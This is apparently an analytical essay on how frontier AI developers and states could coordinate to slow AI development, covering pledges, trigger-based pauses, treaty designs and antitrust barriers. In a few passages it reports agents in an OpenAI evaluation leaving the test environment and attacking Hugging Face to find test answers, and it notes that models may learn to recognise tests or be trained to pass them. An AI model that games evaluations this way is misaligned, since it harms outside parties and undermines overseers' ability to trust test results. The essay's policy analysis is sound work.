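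The model is more persuasive about ordinary products than about catastrophes. Nobody in it has to estimate the risk in advance, but developers learn about the risk by seeing who succeeds over many races, and a large enough disaster might end the races. The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the unsafe developer, so a 30% chance of disaster counts as acceptable if the developer can go 50% faster. People outside the companies would probably disagree, and a rule that lets a developer refuse the pledge without penalty would be too lenient for them.

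O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the *Windfall Clause* in 2020. As Han and colleagues describe it, developers would commit in advance to share with society a large part of any enormous profit from winning the race. The pledge is cheap while that profit is unlikely. If a company has a 1% chance of a $1 trillion windfall and promises to give away half, the expected cost is $5 billion. If it waits until the chance is 50%, the expected cost is $250 billion. The veil of uncertainty applies here too, because a company that doesn't expect to win gives up little and may benefit if a rival wins.

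Sharing the prize wouldn't necessarily make the race much safer. In Han and colleagues' model without pledges or punishment, giving away half the prize lowers the risk at which safe conduct prevails only from 77.5% to 77.2%, because careful and reckless winners give up the same share. Letting careful winners keep a larger share would help more. Han and colleagues also say that the Windfall Clause needs substantial legal infrastructure, whereas ordinary contracts could enforce safety pledges.

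### Preparing to slow down before deciding to

The employees who signed the July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option of slowing down to gain time, but left open whether anyone should use it. Axios reported that, according to Altman, OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

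The request was modest enough that people with very different views of the danger could sign it. The petition had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it a few days later. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Mowshowitz quotes a rough early count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that found 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. The signatories included many senior researchers, but most employees of these companies did not sign.

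The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories don't agree with one another. Their comments, which akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, copied from the petition's website, show how far apart they are:

- **Whether the danger has arrived.** Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI is afraid of every path he can see that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future.
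- **Who should act.** John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic considers the risks too serious for voluntary commitments and wants binding oversight now.
- **What could go wrong.** Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a sudden one in a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warns that many proposals for a pause would concentrate power in a few hands.

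Dawn Song of Meta argues for preparing to pace AI before a crisis. She calls pacing a potentially extreme measure that may never be necessary, but says nobody can safely invent it in the middle of a crisis. She also warns against arbitrary thresholds that miss the real risk and hold back innovation. Lauren Deason, also of Meta, supports international cooperation partly to define what the ability to pace AI would mean.

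Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the petition understated the danger. In comments that Mowshowitz reprints, Soares objects that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz replies that the ambiguity is deliberate and was the right choice, because a blunter text would have lost signatures.

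Both have a point. The petition asked a government to do the work and required almost nothing from the companies that signed, so their endorsements are weak evidence that they would accept a limit. But people who disagree about when to slow down can still agree to prepare. The petition also made it easier to ask for more. In September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies themselves to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026).

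### The right to leave

A developer that fears committing too early may sign if it can leave later. In the basic example, the danger is real with a probability of 0.3, and joining costs 2 and saves 10 if it is. Now suppose a developer that joins early may leave once the danger is disproved, by which time it has spent only *k* = 0.5. If the danger is real, it stays and gains 8. Joining early is therefore worth

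0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 2.4 − 0.35 = 2.05,

compared with 1.0 without the right to leave. Waiting is still worth 2.4*s*, so it is better only if *s* exceeds 2.05/2.4, or about 0.85. Without the exit, the break-even point was 0.42.

This improvement depends on disproving the danger quickly and correctly. If disproving it takes so long that the developer has already spent 1.5, joining early is worth 1.35 and the break-even point falls to 0.56. If signatories instead wrongly dismiss a real danger one time in five and leave after spending 0.5, joining early is worth 1.54 and the break-even point is 0.64. Even so, the developer has more reason to join early than it had without an exit.

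A right to leave for any reason could destroy the agreement, though. In the three-country example, the country that turns out to gain least would get 10.5 by leaving and nothing by staying. Early signing helped there only because the countries could not leave once they learned their positions. Whether a developer can leave should therefore depend on evidence about the common danger, not on whether it discovers that it would do better outside.

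Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty could end. Most focus on how a single state may withdraw. Several let a state leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying the treaty kept it from developing defenses against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other parties still dispute whether its withdrawal was valid.

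Instead, states often limit how long an agreement binds them. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* found in a random sample of agreements that states use fixed terms more often when they are more uncertain. A fixed term insures them against a change in what they expect to gain, and without it they may not sign.

Finke's own design is an agreement between states, not companies. For five years, the NATO members and China would cap the computing power used to train an AI model. During that time, a new organization would propose *relaxation conditions*, the tests that must be met before the cap rises. If the states couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

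A state could also withdraw during the term because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to match the signatories and starts building a data center. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data center so far is about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began could respond in time. Four months is fairly short, since about 72% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements were at least that long. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

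The relaxation conditions are harder to write because those that outsiders can check most easily are often poor measures of safety. The table lists Finke's ratings of four options and a weakness of each.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Developers can spend the time preparing to speed up |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Safety under the cap says little about safety without it |
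| Safety research and society's preparedness have advanced enough | High | Medium | States may disagree with the experts who judge this |
| Countries have created a joint AI project | Medium | High | A state whose membership is required can block it |

Finke prefers to start with the cap and settle the conditions later, when everyone knows more. This resembles the compromise that did well in Finus and Pintassilgo's models, but it gives a state that wants to race a reason to obstruct the talks. If that state rejects every proposed condition and then refuses an extension, the cap ends. Keeping the cap in place until the parties accept a replacement would remove that incentive, though fewer states might sign such an agreement.

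### Vague promises and broken ones

Critics object that early commitments are usually too vague to restrict anyone. But a vague start did not stop the effort to protect the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states committed to research but not to binding cuts, and they agreed to those cuts later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke thinks AI develops too quickly for this approach, and so would include restrictions in the first stage.

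The models also support vague promises less than they seem to. In Finus and Pintassilgo's model, member countries can leave the size of their cuts open because they have already agreed to choose what is best for the group. The Seoul signatories each set their own thresholds and had no such shared rule. An early commitment can leave the numbers open if it settles who will set them, by when, and what happens if they can't agree.

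Critics also say that signatories drop early promises when keeping them becomes inconvenient. They have good evidence, including the unkept Seoul promises and Anthropic's decision to abandon its pledge to pause. States do the same. The Paris climate agreement required new reports on emission targets by February 2025, but only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted one by that September. The United States has withdrawn from the agreement twice.

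Han and colleagues' result depends on punishing those who break their pledges, and the right penalty is hard to set in an early agreement. The parties choose it when breaking the promise would gain them little, but the potential gain grows as the technology becomes more valuable. A $1 billion fine might deter a company in the first year and seem a minor expense by the fifth. A penalty set as a share of revenue, like the larger fines under the EU's AI Act, would at least grow with the company. The Windfall Clause has an extreme form of the same problem, because the company would owe nothing until it had become enormously rich, and by then it could afford a very long legal fight.

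## Agreements that take effect when a danger sign appears

Developers may accept a severe limit more readily if it might never apply to them. They could sign an agreement now that requires only preparation at first. They would have to stop training or hold back a model only if a *trigger* occurred, meaning an event or measurement specified in advance. The Seoul commitments already worked roughly like this, except that each company set its own threshold and judged its own models. Stricter designs give all the parties a common trigger, or let an outsider decide whether it has occurred.

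### What a trigger agreement is worth

In the worked example, the danger is real with a probability of 0.3, and restraint costs a developer 2 and saves it 10 if it is. A developer that waits without preparing has a late-agreement chance of 0.4, which makes waiting worth 0.96. Suppose that negotiating a trigger agreement costs 0.1 and raises this chance to 0.8. Waiting is then worth

0.3 × 0.8 × 8 − 0.1 = 1.82,

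compared with 1.0 for accepting the restraint now.

Signing in advance settles the deal, but the danger sign still has to come in time and the agreement still has to work. If each has a three-in-four chance, the combined chance is only 0.56. Raising it to 0.8 would require a chance of about 0.9 for each, so the parties would also have to improve their tests and inspections. Even at 0.56, waiting is worth about 1.25.

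A trigger agreement can also attract skeptics. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 5% would expect to lose 1.5 by restraining itself now. Under the trigger agreement, it would expect to gain 0.22, slightly more than the 0.16 it would expect to gain by waiting unprepared.

These figures hold only if the trigger never fires by mistake. Suppose it fires in one out of ten cases where there is no danger, and a false alarm lowers a developer's payoff by the full 2. The first developer's value then falls only from 1.82 to 1.68, but the skeptic's falls from 0.22 to 0.03, so the skeptic would refuse to sign.

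Developers and the public may also want different triggers. Suppose a more sensitive trigger raises the chance of a late agreement from 0.8 to 0.9 but also raises the rate of false alarms from 10% to 30%. The first developer gains 0.24 from better protection and loses 0.28 to false alarms, so it prefers the less sensitive trigger. If the agreement would save society 50, the better protection is worth 1.44, and the more sensitive trigger is clearly better for society. Developers that write their own trigger will therefore tend to set it too high, even if they judge the danger honestly.

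### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed design for companies dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose five steps:

1. **Test.** Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
2. **Pause.** If a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and stops publishing related research.
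3. **Notify.** Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. **Investigate.** The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, and tries to make it safer. It may also limit who can use the model and how.
5. **Resume.** Work restarts only when the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

A developer that pauses alone after a bad test result falls behind its rivals, so it has some reason not to test too thoroughly. If its closest rivals are notified and have to stop as well, testing honestly puts it at less of a disadvantage. Each developer also has a reason to share safety research, because it would have to stop its own work if a rival failed a test.

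The scheme requires developers not to release the weights of frontier models, since they can't restrict access to a model that anyone can download. Alaga and Schuett leave the hardest definitions open: how dangerous a capability must be, which models count as similar, and which research counts as related. Rivals could easily disagree about which models are similar, as Anthropic might have if OpenAI's concerns about Astra had triggered a pause.

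Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
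| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

They consider voluntary pausing the easiest option to arrange and the least desirable. Under a contract, a developer could still continue and pay the penalty, though tying the penalty to revenue would make this more expensive. They favor the mutual auditor for the near term because it would apply the same tests to everyone and could watch for violations. They think the law should eventually require pauses. In 2023 they knew of only one organization that could fill the auditor's role, ARC Evals, now called METR. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has announced that METR can order a pause.

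A leading developer might raise a false alarm to trigger a pause and hold back its rivals, and a company that has fallen behind might do the same to catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, since a false alarm would probably need the cooperation of several teams. Developers might also keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, then advance suddenly when it ends. A pause that restricts only large training runs could therefore save less time than it appears to.

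Testing can be dangerous too, because evaluators have to draw out the dangerous behavior they are testing for. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the July 2026 break-in began while OpenAI was measuring how well an unreleased model could exploit software vulnerabilities, and its agents attacked Hugging Face in search of the test answers. An agreement that requires more tests needs to include rules for containing them.

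### A treaty between states

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a similar arrangement between states in Time in November 2024. Countries including the United States and China would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came "too close" to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes would decide when AI had reached that point. Barten meant this partly as an answer to people who think a pause would be premature, since it would not affect existing models. Developers could also continue with more general models if they showed that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year. Nobody has a reliable way to measure a risk that small for AI, so developers might rarely be able to use this exception.

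The fuller version, by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, has two stages:

- **Oversight.** Training a model with more than a set amount of computing would bring it under the treaty. The safety institutes would set and revise this amount, and could add other measures.
- **A pause.** The institutes would test these models at intervals during development. If they found an unacceptable risk of misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the state would have to make sure that work on the model stopped.

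Crossing the computing threshold therefore starts an inspection but doesn't stop anything by itself. The treaty's pause is also narrower than the one in the 2024 proposal, because it applies only to the model that the institutes judged unsafe. Similar models elsewhere would continue until they failed their own tests, whereas coordinated pausing would stop them immediately.

The treaty covers both military and civilian models, with no exception for an international research laboratory. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing each customer used. States would track chips and carry out inspections.

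Barten argues that countries that sign will want to verify one another's compliance. That is plausible, but a country can want its rival to comply and still want to cheat itself. The safety institutes are independent of the companies, but the governments that fund them may want their own industry to win. Scholefield and colleagues also concede that people may respond only to concrete harm. They want companies to start reporting incidents before any treaty exists, partly to build support for one.

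### OpenAI's capability thresholds

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed standards that would apply to all frontier developers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the models are doing.

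Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind competitors. They say OpenAI's September pause in training put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable rules.

They think the most promising measure for the thresholds is *perplexity*, used alongside other tests. A language model works by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen before, and a lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's scores eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They are logarithms. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual, we can convert them into the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token:

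| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model: groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further major abilities, as yet unknown |

Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. This is a reason to use perplexity as a trigger, because developers could agree to stop at a given score before anyone knew which abilities to test for. Pachocki wants developers to commit to a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so developers may not have long to agree.

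Pachocki admits that perplexity has four weaknesses as a measure. Developers use different training data and test texts, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also doesn't reflect improvements made outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. Finally, some text is inherently unpredictable, so scores can't fall below a certain floor, and nobody knows where that floor is. As models approach it, a small improvement in the score may bring a large gain in ability. If the floor were 0.60, for example, moving from 0.80 to 0.75 would cover a quarter of the remaining distance, and moving from 0.70 to 0.65 would cover half.

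The most serious problem is probably that the measure leaves out training done after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though the models are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score could have allowed all of that progress. Pretraining has since improved quickly again, so the measure may be more useful now, but a developer that reached the limit could turn back to other methods.

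Microsoft's AI chief raised a similar doubt, saying that different developers' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's scores because the company measured them on its own internal code, according to the Spanish-language Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Diario TI also reports that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

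In his second essay, published the same day, Amodei also wanted developers to meet safety thresholds before going further. But he would put the thresholds into law and let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, thinks this is still too weak. A trigger agreement that lets development resume won't satisfy someone who believes no safeguard could be good enough.

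### Comparing the triggers

An ideal trigger would fire early, be hard to dispute and rest on evidence that outsiders can see, but no available trigger meets all three criteria.

| Trigger | When it can fire | How developers could dispute or game it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Before or during training | By using computing more efficiently, or in stages that don't count | The developer and its cloud provider |
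| Perplexity | During or just after pretraining | By choosing favorable test text, or improving the model in later training | The developer |
| Dangerous-capability tests | During or after training | By training the model to pass, or questioning what the test shows | The developer and any evaluators it admits |
| Incidents | After something has gone wrong | By hiding the incident, or denying that it was serious | The developer, the victim and sometimes the public |
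| Expert judgment | At any stage, if experts have access | By choosing friendly experts, or rejecting their reasoning | Whoever controls the experts' access |

A computing threshold can take effect before a dangerous model exists, and outsiders can partly check it through chip sales and cloud records. But it is a crude measure of danger. The thresholds in the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as training methods improve. If efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a developer could stay within a limit of 10²⁵ operations and train a model that would take eight times that many today. One proposal would therefore revise the threshold as often as every couple of months. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity was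 a better measure than computing power because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

Tests measure danger more directly, but changing the wording of a prompt can greatly change the results. The UK's safety institute has said that tests can't certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a randomized trial of whether novices could make such a weapon with AI's help. A trial like this would take longer than a quiz and need careful safeguards.

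Developers can also train a model to pass a known test. Alaga and Schuett recommend keeping some test questions secret and using long tests that involve people. Evaluators also have to test the model that the company releases, since the version of GPT-4 that outsiders examined in 2023 wasn't the final one. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing when they are being tested, which would make a reassuring result less reliable even if the developer were honest.

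Incidents come latest but are the hardest to explain away. Whether an incident triggers the agreement still depends heavily on the wording. The Hugging Face break-in would have set off a trigger based on agents leaving a test environment and attacking an outside company, but not one based on deaths or large financial losses. Expert judgment is the most flexible trigger because experts could allow for such differences. It is also the easiest to reject, for the same reasons that rivals disbelieve each other's warnings.

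Combining triggers helps. In the treaty, crossing an easily checked computing threshold brings in experts, who decide whether work must stop. An incident could likewise start an immediate investigation at every developer with a similar model. A false alarm from the early trigger would then lead to an inspection instead of a halt in training.

### Does a trigger only move the quarrel?

Developers that can't agree on a pause today may just argue later about whether the danger sign has appeared. In a 2023 survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 experts thought that developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Almost everyone can agree with that because the statement doesn't define "sufficiently". The argument would also come at a bad time, when the new model is most valuable and the leading developer knows exactly how much it would lose by pausing.

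The objection is strong when the trigger is vague and the developers interpret it themselves, but weaker if they have already chosen a judge, who can decide while they are still arguing. They may also find it easier to choose a fair judge before they know whose model will fail first.

The burden of proof matters just as much. Under coordinated pausing, a developer carries on unless its model fails a test, so it can continue during a long dispute about the test. Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing a threshold, so they would have to wait until any dispute was resolved. Miotti and Wasil, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, also want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Putting the burden on developers gives those that want to move ahead a reason to cooperate with the judge. But it also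 makes false alarms more likely, and the skeptical developer in the worked example would then probably not sign.

The parties will argue about restarting too. Alaga and Schuett point out that developers whose models haven't failed will probably want to resume before the developer that caused the pause does. If each decides for itself, the pause may end as soon as the least patient company resumes. A collective vote would prevent this, but a vote among rivals on when they may all sell better products raises antitrust problems.

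### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a coordinated pause as illegal *per se*, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

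A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. An American engineering association once banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, whose risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from customers and state governments.

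The legal risk depends on the version of coordinated pausing:

- Voluntary pausing carries little risk, because each company decides alone and there is no agreement.
- A pausing agreement carries the most, because competitors promise one another to limit what they supply.
- A mutual auditor is easier to defend, because each company signs only with the auditor. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work, so a court might see a joint restraint anyway.
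- A legal requirement largely removes the problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

Alaga and Schuett, who say they aren't antitrust experts, suggest that developers could, as a precaution, make their commitments independently, leave any mention of a pause out of their warnings to rivals, and pass information through an auditor. But according to Felstead, the things a pause needs to work (commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating) also help prove that an illegal agreement exists. Alaga and Schuett also warn developers not to retaliate against companies that stay out, which would rule out a private version of the trade restrictions that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. European law has a similar ban on agreements that restrict competition.

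#### The lawsuit against four developers

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is the series of public endorsements on September 12. They say the coordination began with a July statement about the pressure not to slow down alone (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

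The plaintiffs accept that development needs to slow down, but argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Their case is probably weakest on the agreement itself, because the four executives endorsed an idea in public without setting a speed, a date or a penalty. A signed contract that takes effect when a danger sign appears would give future plaintiffs much better evidence.

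#### The waiver and the Accord

Amodei had expected this kind of trouble. His essay calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and asks the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the waiver as permission for competing labs to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman replied that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption, and he is right about steps a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators or publishing perplexity scores. The common limits OpenAI proposed in November are different, because developers would be promising one another not to build beyond a certain point.

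The White House Accord's six signatories can discuss this at their regular meetings, and Altman has suggested that perplexity could be part of that work. But the Accord has no legal force, so it can't exempt anyone from the Sherman Act. The president's signature may make a federal lawsuit less likely, but it doesn't bind the states or prevent customers from bringing a class action. Felstead notes that states can sue regardless of what federal officials decide. Meetings about how to test models are fairly easy to defend. If the companies used the meetings to agree on when everyone must stop training, they would face much the same legal risk as without the Accord.

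The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty. They have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when courts should judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. A law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would be cleaner, though he considers it the least likely option in the near term.

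#### Objections to an exemption

Critics fear that developers would use an exemption to protect their profits. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's plan would create a cartel of established companies. Felstead, who supports a narrow mechanism for safety, also opposes a general exemption for AI companies and says any special treatment needs conditions to prevent ordinary collusion.

A trigger agreement is somewhat easier to defend against this charge than a permanent speed limit. It restricts nothing until a model fails a test, it covers only similar models, and it ends when they are safe enough. These protections depend on an outsider making the decisions. If the companies chose the test, judged the result and voted on when to restart, they could call a pause whenever a new competitor was catching up. An exemption could therefore cover only pauses that an independent auditor or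 regulator starts and ends, and exclude talks about prices, customers and release plans. Smaller developers would still need some say in the tests, since a standard written by six large companies could be expensive for everyone else to meet.

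## Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some developers are more sure that the danger is real than that their rivals will restrain themselves. These developers can promise to restrain themselves if the others do the same, whether or not a danger sign has appeared. Treaties have long contained conditions like this, and AI companies have put versions of them in their safety policies. A company may promise to stop if its rivals do, but it may also reserve the right to relax its rules if they relax theirs.

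### Minimum participation thresholds

A *minimum participation threshold* is a rule that an agreement binds nobody until enough parties have joined. The 1987 Montreal Protocol would take effect on January 1, 1989, only if it had been ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it restricted. A country could therefore ratify early without cutting its consumption alone. Enough countries ratified for the treaty to take effect on schedule.

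This protection works even in the prisoner's dilemma, where each developer gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. Suppose A and B can sign an enforceable agreement that takes effect only if both sign. If B signs, A gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing, because without A's signature B is free to race too. If B refuses, A gets 1 either way. Signing is therefore never worse for A and may be better, however little it trusts B. Requiring both signatures rules out the two outcomes in which one developer restrains alone. It doesn't remove the temptation to cheat afterwards, so the agreement still needs verification and penalties.

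With more developers, the outcome depends on how many must sign for the agreement to take effect. Suppose there are ten, and each one that restrains itself gives all ten 1 unit of protection but loses 2 units itself. If the agreement requires all ten, each gets 8 when everyone signs and 0 if anyone refuses, so nobody can free-ride. If it requires only eight, then eight sign and get 6 each, while the two outsiders get 8 each. No member wants to leave, because the agreement would collapse, and neither outsider wants to join, because it would gain 1 and lose 2. The total for all ten developers is then 64, compared with 80 when everyone signs.

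But a threshold of ten is fragile. If each of ten developers has an independent 90% chance of being willing to sign at all, the chance that all ten are willing is only 35%, while the chance that at least eight are is 93%.

#### How Kyoto gave Russia a veto

Before the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, adopted in December 1997, could take effect, 55 countries had to ratify it. These had to include industrialized countries that together produced at least 55% of all industrialized countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which produced about 36%, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. That left about 64%, so any country with more than about 9%, including Russia with about 17%, could now block the treaty by staying out.

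The American refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol gave Russia a veto over the treaty's entry into force, which no country had when negotiators wrote the rule. Russia used the veto to bargain. It ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

Kyoto also illustrates the opposite problem. Its threshold was low enough for the treaty to take effect without the largest emitter in the group, so the countries that joined had to cut emissions while a major competitor didn't. A threshold protects early joiners from a rival's absence only if it can't be met without that rival. Montreal's threshold was higher, and its trade restrictions gave countries another reason to join.

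#### Whom to count

An agreement that takes effect only once enough AI developers join would have to define "enough." If the threshold were eight companies, eight small ones could bring the agreement into force while the leaders kept racing. If the threshold were based on computing power, a few large companies could each block it.

Computing power is also a poor guide to which rivals could overtake a developer that has slowed down. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese developers, according to the Institute for Progress estimate. If that ratio holds for the two groups as a whole, the Americans have about 94% of the combined total. They could meet a 90% threshold without any Chinese developer signing, although Chinese models are only about seven months behind. Developers worried about China would need to name particular companies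 or require a minimum from each country, much as Kyoto combined two tests.

### The pledge to stop if everyone stops

The campaign StopTheRace planned a protest outside the offices of major AI companies on March 21, 2026, to demand that each commit to a *mutual pause*, meaning that it would stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to do so. Scott Alexander described the request in *Open Thread 424* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The campaign did not target Google DeepMind because Demis Hassabis had already agreed informally to something similar in principle. Anthropic had expressed interest, but the safety policy it had just adopted stopped short of an explicit commitment.

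Alexander thought the request was reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that protests would mainly raise awareness. The protests put little pressure on the companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that a few dozen to a couple of hundred people came to the rally outside Anthropic's office.

A company risks almost nothing by promising to join a safety commitment if its rivals do, so a refusal is more informative than a promise. A company that refuses can't cite a fear of being left behind and must have some other objection, such as doubts about compliance or a belief that the benefits of AI are too large to postpone.

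In his second essay, Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone stopped, including authoritarian states, so the essay leaves open whether Anthropic would join a pause that covered everyone. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, but that promise depends on the company's view of the danger, not on what its rivals do.

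The pledge's phrase "every other AI company in the world" includes thousands of firms that will never train a frontier model, and any of them could block the pause. A list of named developers would fix this, though someone would have to add newcomers. Another problem is that if two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their promises without ever stopping. To avoid this, each could promise to stop on a fixed date once the other has signed the same promise.

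#### From companies to countries

Most campaigners for a pause have wanted one that depends on others joining. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, also from March 2026, Alexander makes fun of opponents who treat every such proposal as a call for America to stop alone. He quotes the activist group PauseAI, which wants a treaty that China would also have to sign. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants major powers to say they are willing to halt, with enough of them doing so that none would be at a disadvantage.

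David Krueger, the keynote speaker at the March protests, proposed that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then other countries. The companies' promises would require little of them at the start, because none takes effect without the rest. They might still help diplomats, since a government that proposed a pause could show that its own industry wouldn't fight it. But until a Chinese developer or the Chinese government agreed, a pledge conditional on a worldwide pause would leave American companies free to continue.

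### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies have also made their own safety rules depend on what competitors do. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI suggested that this might apply if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Helping a rival would have been a major concession, but OpenAI would decide whether the rival qualified.

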